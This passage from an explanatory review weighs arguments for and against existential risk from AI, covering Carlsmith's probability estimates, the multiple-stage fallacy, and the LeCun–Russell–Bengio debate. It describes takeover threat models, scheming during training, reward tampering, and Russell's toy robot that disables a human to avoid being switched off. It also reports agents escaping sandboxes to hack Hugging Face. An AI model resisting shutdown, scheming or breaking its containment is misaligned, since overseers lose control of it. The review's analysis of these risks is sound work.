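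These points are strong objections to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could seize the world in a week, but much weaker objections to the idea that a huge number of systems could take over by working together. Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. To judge the danger, we therefore need to know how much AI labour there will be and how much of it will serve the systems' own goals, and the short argument includes neither quantity.

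Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue goals, those goals don't match humanity's, and corporations can do things that no individual can. The same three steps therefore imply that corporations will destroy us, but most people regard them as a manageable problem. An obvious reply is that corporations are made up of people, who can restrain them, and are far less clever than a superhuman AI would be. Both differences seem important, but then anyone making the argument has to add them as premises and defend them.

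### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) does include the extra premises. Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
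|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power is good for | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
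| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two 40% estimates, for premises 3 and 5, lower the result most. On premise 3, he expects that making a system safe in every conceivable situation would be very difficult. But developers need only make it safe in the situations it will actually meet, and he is much less sure how difficult that would be. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but very far from the end of human control. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to act after the first disasters.

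In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note does not give new probabilities for the premises, but small increases would be enough. Raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, an increase of at most 11 points each, would give a product of about 10%. Becoming certain of premises 1 and 2 and changing nothing else would also give about 10%, since 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 is 0.099.

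Carlsmith doesn't much trust his exact figures. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

A reader far more worried than Carlsmith might think each of his six premises is 90% likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all six are true would still be only 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%.

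### Does splitting the argument make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of arithmetic misleads people. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and defines it, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying until the answer is small. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination in 2016. If each had a 50% chance, Trump's chance of winning the nomination would have been 1 in 64, but he won it.

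In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. In *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky calculates that this implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. He thinks those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market. Someone who is reluctant to assign probabilities that high can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

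Carlsmith discusses three ways his own method could go wrong. The first is that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate a later one. For example, suppose AI progress will be either sudden or gradual, with equal odds. If it is sudden, premises 3 and 5 are each 90% likely, and if it is gradual, each is 10% likely. Each premise then has a 50% probability overall, and multiplying the two as if they were independent gives 25%. But the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 41%. Learning that premise 3 is true makes sudden progress much more likely, so the probability of premise 5 should rise to 82%.

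The error can also go the other way. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into controlling AI, so premise 4 would make premise 5 less likely than it looked. The remedy is to think harder about each condition, which may not always raise the final estimate.

The second possible error is reluctance to give a premise a very high probability. This is a serious problem when an argument has many near-certain steps, but it doesn't explain much of Carlsmith's 5%. Raising his two highest figures, 80% and 95%, to 100% increases the product only to 6.8%. His total is low mainly because he has definite doubts about premises 3 and 5, so the case that 5% is far too low depends mainly on whether those doubts are justified.

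Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. If the number of premises had been pushing his estimate down, the shorter version should have given a higher one. He admits this is only a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The third possible error is the most serious for Carlsmith's total. A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add "a percentage point or two" for the routes it misses. Critics think the correction should be much larger. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* cites Nate Soares's view that it may be more natural to think of many ways to fail than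 of one chain that must hold. The review adds that humanity has to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just avoid one until a given date. The point about dates is right, and Carlsmith himself says a later date would raise his figure.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that estimating a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". The arithmetic is correct, but whether 95% is too confident depends on the evidence for the particular danger, which the six premises were meant to bring out. Most people, for example, are more than 95% confident that their house won't burn down this year, and that isn't usually considered arrogant.

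*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that staged estimates are systematically too low. Carlsmith replies, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to be true. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", also defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* but grants that people can misuse it.

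Listing many routes to disaster can mislead in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up slightly generous probabilities for many routes makes almost any event look likely. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but if they are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is about 65%. If all ten require AI to become extremely powerful, and the probability of that is 30%, the probability of disaster by these routes can't exceed 30%, however many we list.

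The multiple-stage objection is correct when the probabilities aren't conditional on the earlier stages, when the author could have merged several near-certain stages, or when the list omits important routes to the outcome. Multiplication itself is still valid, because the probability that every claim in a list is true is exactly the product of each claim's probability given the claims before it.

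### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne present an argument with two premises in *AI Survival Stories*: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so they ask how either could be false and find four main "survival stories".

The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (which they call a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have a reason (oversight). They compare these four possibilities to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes, but a disaster happens only if it gets through all four.

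For example, someone who is most hopeful about alignment might give a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20% if there is no plateau, alignment 50% if there is no ban, and oversight 40% if alignment fails. The chance that all four fail is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Each figure assumes that the earlier defences have failed, so the 40% is an estimate for oversight in a world where powerful systems exist and have goals incompatible with human survival, not for oversight in general.

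Someone who gives every story a 90% chance ends up with a risk of 1 in 10,000, and someone who gives every story 10% ends up with a risk of about 66%. The paper mistakenly describes this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival. That is the difference in the chance of destruction, and the chance of survival differs only about threefold. Differences of opinion that look ordinary at each step can therefore produce a gap almost as wide as the one between Yampolskiy and LeCun.

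Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think their framing puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must say how humanity will survive. They support this with a calculation. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance of some plateau. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, you must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if the plateau doesn't come, because 20% × 25% is 5%. Many sceptics probably are that confident, but under this framing they have to explain why.

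The middle part of the *AI Survival Stories* preprint gives reasons to doubt each story. For a technical plateau to happen, AI progress would have to stall despite the money and talent going into the field, and millions of systems of merely human ability might be dangerous enough without further progress. A ban would have to stop a race in which each developer gains from continuing while everyone shares the risk. It might take an accident to get a ban, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power in the United States. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the devices that cause it.

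Alignment doesn't require AI systems to be moral saints. An interest in obscure mathematics would be enough, if they could pursue it without harming anyone. But such systems would still need energy and computers that people also want. And if they flew off into space, AI companies would build new systems that the companies could use.

The case against oversight depends heavily on the length of time considered. The philosophers want humanity to survive for a few thousand years, and small risks accumulate over that time. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster within a thousand years. But this assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. The philosophers reply that new abilities will sometimes get ahead of safety methods, and that enough such periods would be fatal. That is plausible, but the risk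 in each period is as uncertain as anything in Carlsmith's list.

The reversal also still depends on multiplying probabilities. Destruction still requires four failures, so adding a fifth defence with a 50% chance of working halves the estimated probability of destruction. Someone who assigns each defence a 50% chance of working gets 6.25% with four defences and 3.1% with five. The survival stories make the sceptic's assumptions as visible as the concerned person's, but they don't establish which of those assumptions are right.

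### Few premises or a strong conclusion

A person who dislikes long chains of reasoning can argue for a weaker conclusion. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* complains that arguments for extinction risk "often assume way, way too much" without saying so, and offers two premises instead. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since the dawn of our species. The second is that rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer, particularly when powerful nations, companies and AI systems have different goals. The paper concludes that the change could go very badly for human beings.

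This version doesn't need AI systems to be maximisers, to deceive anyone or to seize power. It therefore avoids most of the gaps Grace identifies, and its author deliberately leaves out the probability of extinction. But "possible" is as weak as the "could" in the short argument. To get from "possible" to the title's "nontrivial", we need some idea of how often change of this kind ends in disaster. The first premise also claims a lot, and someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity did will reject it.

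A weak conclusion can still be useful. The author recommends governments that respond sensibly to surprises, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. Most people would want these anyway, so even a slight danger is enough to justify them. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would have far greater downsides, so its supporters need to show that the danger is large.

At the other extreme, a person who is nearly certain of extinction must be nearly certain of every step. To be 95% sure of a chain of six premises, they must be more than 99% sure of each, on average. With two premises the figure falls to about 97.5%, but only because each premise now combines several of the original six. The single premise "If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity" includes almost everything that Carlsmith was unsure about. Linch's four steps are short partly because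 they also combine premises, so they support "can end very badly" much better than "default outcome".

### Has the argument changed?

Critics also complain that the favoured argument keeps changing. Carlsmith cites Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, who suggested in 2019 that the case for AI risk had shifted, though Ngo's views later changed. The seven steps that Quillette drew from *Superintelligence* included an intelligence explosion and a single system that outstrips everyone. Carlsmith gives both less emphasis and tries not to rely on the picture of AI as a utility maximiser.

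Carlsmith agrees that the argument has drifted somewhat in places, but thinks the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong, they might have reasons to disempower us. Unlike some people, he doesn't treat a sudden leap in ability as essential to this idea.

It is reasonable to change an argument when the technology changes. Yudkowsky's point about forgetting boredom dates from 2009, when, Grace guesses, writing out human values by hand seemed closer to the plan. She thinks people kept the lesson after machine learning had made it out of date, and should have revised it instead. But someone who drops a premise that supported much of their confidence should become less confident, unless they have found another premise to replace it.

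The sudden leap was important to the argument because it explained why nobody would have time to react. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith gives three answers. People may see a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems will be better at predicting what their overseers would catch, so the warnings may stop while the danger remains. And some developers will continue anyway, for profit or because they think the risk is small. He compares the situation to climate change, which remains unsolved even though the first calculations date from 1896 and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

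These are good answers, but unlike the older argument, they depend on the premise that people will get warnings and still fail to act on them in time. How likely that is depends at least as much on governments and companies as on AI.

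## The view that the argument is mistaken

Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of the short argument, accepts its first line. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. But he expects that "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs students who may be cleverer. He and the other critics in this group think that a later line is false, or that the whole argument is confused.

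How much an objection of this kind should lower someone's estimate of the risk depends on how sure they are of it. Someone who is 90% sure that a necessary premise is false can still put the risk as high as 10%. To reach LeCun's "effectively zero", they have to be almost certain that the premise is false.

### Drives that evolution gave to animals

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors win status and mates, so we associate it with dominance. But the survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, and they will have whatever goals people set for them. LeCun and Zador add that female Asian elephants are very intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while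 the males fight over mates.

LeCun and Zador agree that AI systems will pursue goals, but they deny the third line of the short argument, that nobody can make sure the goals are the right ones. If they are correct, no AI system will take over by accident, though people could still use AI to do terrible things. The worst case they describe is a third world war between armies of robots that remain under human command.

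Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that it makes no difference whether anyone builds a wish to survive into an AI, because instrumental convergence would give it a reason to survive anyway. In an online argument with LeCun and Zador, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

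Let the reward be 1 and the chance that the human intervenes be *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, without any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. In the model, a safeguard is a penalty, *c*, for harming the human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot doesn't press it if *c* is larger than *p*. A penalty worth a hundred cups of coffee would always be enough. Zador added that a robot that isn't all-powerful has to account for retaliation, which also makes pressing the button less attractive.

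Russell's model proves that an ordinary goal can give a robot a reason to preserve itself, but not that real robots will attack anyone, because their objectives can include other terms. The disagreement is about whether developers can think of all the terms they need. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that we want to avoid this too. A penalty for killing, however large, wouldn't stop the robot from shielding its switch.

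Bengio describes the same problem more generally. Suppose developers give an AI system a goal G and an approximate description S of what counts as safe. If the system can easily achieve G without violating any reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. Otherwise, it will search for a way to achieve G and satisfy S, and is likely to find a loophole that fits the wording of S but not its intent, as a company's lawyers find loopholes in the law.

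LeCun's best answer is that people can correct an objective when it goes wrong. He cited Facebook, where he then worked, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because clever engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both men are right about the case, since the engineers made a serious mistake and then corrected it. But a system that could plan around its overseers might resist correction, which Facebook's software had no way to do.

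LeCun also proposed that other, equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as one part of some neural networks judges what another part produces. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. A network trained against a judge that never changes learns to produce one kind of output that the judge happens to score highly. A second AI system could therefore help, but somebody would have to keep correcting it too.

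LeCun has not changed his mind since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the OpenAI agents that, in July 2026, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. Bengio had drawn the opposite lesson in September. Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* quotes him saying that companies are now building AIs with "their own goals that go against the intentions" of their developers.

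LeCun's description of the agents is a weak answer to Russell, because Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what people asked. LeCun's point about the sandboxes is stronger, because better containment might well have prevented the attack, but it is a reason to trust oversight and has nothing to do with evolution.

The argument from evolution lowers the probability only a little, because it refutes a reason for worry that Russell doesn't use. The claim about safeguards would lower it much more. Bengio guessed in 2019 that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio has since added a case that good safeguards in responsible companies wouldn't prevent, in which a few people who would welcome rule by AI deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself.

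### Gradual progress and countermeasures

LeCun also doubts that any AI system could get far enough ahead to be unstoppable. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI improves gradually, in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over humanity, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

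*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including LeCun. In the reconstruction, LeCun argues that an AI system trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will block the attack as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In the 2019 exchange he went further and said a machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI would win every time if the two had similar computing resources.

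Someone who holds this view can accept the first three lines of the short argument. They think the fourth doesn't follow, because people would have the time and means to respond to systems with bad goals.

LeCun thinks AI still has a long way to go. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes his complaint that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He says today's systems do well at coding and mathematics because those are predictable in a way the physical world isn't. But he has also said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably with a new design, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks.

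Bengio replies that AI doesn't need every human ability to become dangerous. Matching the best AI researchers would be enough. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and might get from human-level AI to far beyond it within months. LeCun's account gives this some support, because he says current systems do well at coding and mathematics, which are a large part of AI research. He would say that these systems lack new ideas, and that running more copies wouldn't produce any.

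Bengio also doubts that defence will keep pace. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, and defenders would still have to find a cure. Armies seldom use such weapons because the disease might infect their own side, but an AI system can't catch a disease. The comparison with spam also has a limit, because a filter that misses one junk message in every 1,000 is excellent, but that failure rate would be too high for engineered plagues.

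LeCun's wish to spread AI widely makes this problem harder. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". That concern is reasonable, and Bengio shares some of it. But once a company has published a model, it can't fix the copies when someone finds a way to misuse them.

The comparison with aircraft supports LeCun only if early accidents with AI are small enough to learn from. He notes that early jetliners lost their wings. Engineers studied the wreckage and built better planes, and each crash killed only the people on board or nearby. Gradual progress makes small early accidents more likely, but LeCun's argument depends on these accidents continuing to provide warnings as systems improve, and Carlsmith thinks they may not.

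Countermeasures also depend on someone worrying about the risk in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and try to prevent them, so it can't be a reason for them to stop.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun said that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". On this view, disaster happens only if many things all go wrong. If progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, this should make disaster much less likely. But to remove the risk, defences would have to stop every fatal attack, and past defences have mostly worked only after a few failures.

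### Intelligence, power and slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In their sense, a normal technology can still change the world, as electricity and the internet did, but it does so over decades and people remain in control of it.

Their first reason is that after a method is invented, someone still has to turn it into a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their factories around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators and managers there want evidence that a system is reliable.

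Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that intelligence is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Grace in her comparison of Alice and Bob, they think people today owe their power to technology, which they think includes AI, and not to better brains. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at some of the tasks that matter most for a takeover, such as persuading people to act against their own interests. They would put less effort into giving AI perfect goals and more into limiting what it can do, through audits, monitoring and human control of important decisions.

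In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun similarly says there is "nothing qualitatively different" between the AI revolution and earlier technological revolutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly deny the first line of the short argument, because they don't think there is a single scale on which AI could surpass us. Russell gave a good reply to this kind of point when the technology writer Kevin Kelly made it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but their survival still depends on what people decide.

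They mainly dispute the step from AI surpassing people to things ending very badly, and the evidence on how quickly AI is adopted is mixed. LeCun and Manyika's conversation includes some examples of very fast adoption. LeCun says that nearly every phone that recognised speech was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers on the method. Automatic emergency braking took a few years to reach cars. The slower adoption of braking fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety slows adoption, but a few years is much less than several decades.

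A more serious problem is that institutions mainly slow down authorised uses. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy an AI system, but an agent that breaks into the hospital's computers doesn't need its approval. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio warns of agents that can get through cybersecurity barriers and "enter any company". The July attack on Hugging Face was a breach of this sort. Still, getting into a computer is much easier than running a country against the wishes of its people, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the short argument doesn't explain how an AI would do the second.

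Bengio cites a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it could see the Facebook pages of the person it was trying to convince. The result is worrying, but changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to betray their employer. The study also compared GPT-4 with ordinary people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about trained people.

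Another reason for doubt, according to Bengio, is that companies may not want to be as careful as the institutions around them. Fossil fuel companies knew that other people would bear most of the harm from climate change. A company that gains from handing decisions to AI has a similar reason to do it too soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground Between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI within a few years. The two sides agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So for anyone who thinks such systems are far away, the normal-technology view lowers the probability of disaster in the coming years, perhaps greatly. It is much less reassuring about a world that already has them.

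### Human data and the counting argument

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, dispute the third line of the short argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They discuss the fear of "scheming", in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that a huge number of different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it honestly helpful. If training could produce any of these goals, a schemer looks much more likely.

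Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, suppose we describe animals by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible descriptions. We train a network to identify which ones describe dogs, using 1,000 of them and holding back the other 24. There are about 16.8 million (2^24) ways to label those 24, all consistent with perfect results in training, and only one is entirely correct. If we judged only by counting these labelings, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on the 24 new descriptions. In practice, networks often do well on examples that weren't in their training data.

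So, as Gyges also argued, the number of possibilities tells us little unless we know which ones training favours.

Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count every possible pattern of answers equally, because training finds some patterns much more easily than others. If we give more weight to simple patterns, we correctly expect networks to learn about dogs. Hubinger thinks a count weighted this way still favours scheming, because many simple goals would lead to it. He may be right, but nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of a goal inside a real network, so it is hard to see how either side could complete the calculation.

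Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals doesn't show that disaster is likely, but the failure of that argument is not a reason to think AI is safe. If someone argues that your brakes must be faulty because brakes can fail in so many ways, you can reject the reasoning and still not know whether your brakes work.

*AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) bases its positive case on how developers train AI. It points out that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a network, which no parent or teacher can do with a child's brain. It also argues that systems trained on human writing learn human values early, because moral judgements appear throughout that writing. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

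This is a strong reason to expect AI systems to understand what people value. Whether they will act on that understanding is less certain, since a con artist also understands his victims. Bengio warns against assuming that AI will share our instincts, because developers also train systems to maximise rewards. A system might learn to tamper with the reward itself, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the reward away.

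In Seoul, 박 reports, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But he complained to Manyika that fine-tuning covers only the common questions, and that there is always a "long tail" of others on which a system that had seemed very clever looks stupid. He was talking about knowledge, but good behaviour probably has the same weakness.

Roughly human values might not be enough to make an AI safe. Bengio points out that when Europeans with far better technology invaded the Americas, the result was catastrophic for the people already living there, even though both sides belonged to the same species and had the same basic instincts. If Belrose and Pope are right about training, the risk is much lower than Yudkowsky thinks, though by their own estimate it isn't zero.

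### Untestable claims and the literal-minded genius

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the whole argument unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what would prove it false, and how we would know we were getting close to danger. He also denies the second line of the short argument, because he thinks a machine can't come to want things any more than a toaster can.

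The remark about toasters is less convincing now that companies sell systems that make plans and carry them out. The question about testing is better. Concerned people often treat bad behaviour by an AI system as a warning, but say that good behaviour may come before Bostrom's treacherous turn. By Bayes' rule, they can't count both as evidence of danger. If seeing bad behaviour raises their estimate of the risk, then not seeing it must lower that estimate at least slightly.

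Bengio accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future like those climate scientists use. The only available numbers are people's judgements, which he thinks deserve some weight but can't settle policy alone. He would also reason about particular questions, such as how a system might acquire dangerous goals. People can already test some of these, for example by checking whether systems look for loopholes in their instructions. Nobody can safely test either side's claim about whether a superhuman system would take over. The two sides also disagree about which of them has to prove its case.

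Some critics also see a contradiction in an AI that is smart enough to defeat humanity but stupid enough to take its instructions too literally. In the most careful version of this objection, which Russell quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve the goals people gave it without understanding that it was causing those people problems.

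Russell answers that the program might understand this perfectly well, but if its goal leaves out something people care about, the damage to that thing is "none of its concern". Similarly, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it removes the contradiction.

But Russell's reply applies most clearly to a machine that pursues a fixed goal, which he calls the standard model of AI. Developers could instead train a system to do what people mean, and its understanding of people would then help it behave well. Brooks's objection is a good reason to give up stories in which an AI destroys the world through a simple misunderstanding. It doesn't affect stories in which training has given the system the wrong goal, so it justifies only a slightly lower estimate of the risk.

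Andreessen's complaint that the claim can't be tested is a reason to distrust anyone who is very sure either way, including LeCun as well as Yampolskiy. It isn't a reason to think that disaster is unlikely, because a claim can be true even if nobody can test it.

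## The view that the argument draws attention from harms already happening

LeCun and Russell disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but other critics are more bothered by how much people talk about one. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter with more than 2,000 signatures. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023).

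They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They said companies were taking people's work without permission to train their systems, workers who filtered the output were developing post-traumatic stress, synthetic media were spreading prejudice, and a few people were gaining even more power. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender add wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wages stolen through management software. Mitchell, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

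The four also think that talk of powerful digital minds shifts the blame from people to machines. They write that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a landlord's software turns away black tenants, people designed and sold that software, and the landlord chose to use it. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. OpenAI told a frightening story about what the model had done but left out the prompts and help people had given it, so the model seemed to have acted more independently than it had.

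Gebru and Bender don't believe the short argument either. Hanna and Bender compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. But the complaint about distraction doesn't depend on the argument being wrong. Suppose a mining company keeps warning a town about earthquakes while dust from its mine makes people ill. The warnings may be correct and still leave the town paying too little attention to the dust. Someone can accept all four lines of the short argument and think people talk about it too much, or reject it and think the talk does no harm.

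The argument's simplicity may help it draw attention from present harms. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because of the vivid stories in books like Bostrom's, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. It takes much longer to explain how biased training data leads to a bad medical decision.

### Who gains from the warnings

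Critics also say the warnings serve AI companies' interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead talk about enormous future risks, which makes present ones look small and implies that only the makers of the technology can control it. As evidence, he notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. He says she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

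This order of events fits his theory, but it would also fit ordinary lobbying about costs and competition. Frightening people about your own product is also a risky way to avoid regulation. When a company says its technology could become vastly more powerful, the obvious public response, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, is to ask why the company is racing to build it. A company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe. The profit doesn't make the warning false, though it is a reason to check the warning against the views of people who have nothing to sell.

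Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument. It assumes that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for future AI.

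It also assumes that these effects would distract people from dealing with the harm AI does today. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if talk of existential risk drew attention from present harms.

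They also doubt that attention to one risk has to come at the expense of another, although they accept that there may be some trade-offs. They cite Grunewald's *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), which found that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown. This finding doesn't rule out some distraction, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

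### What headlines did to people's concern

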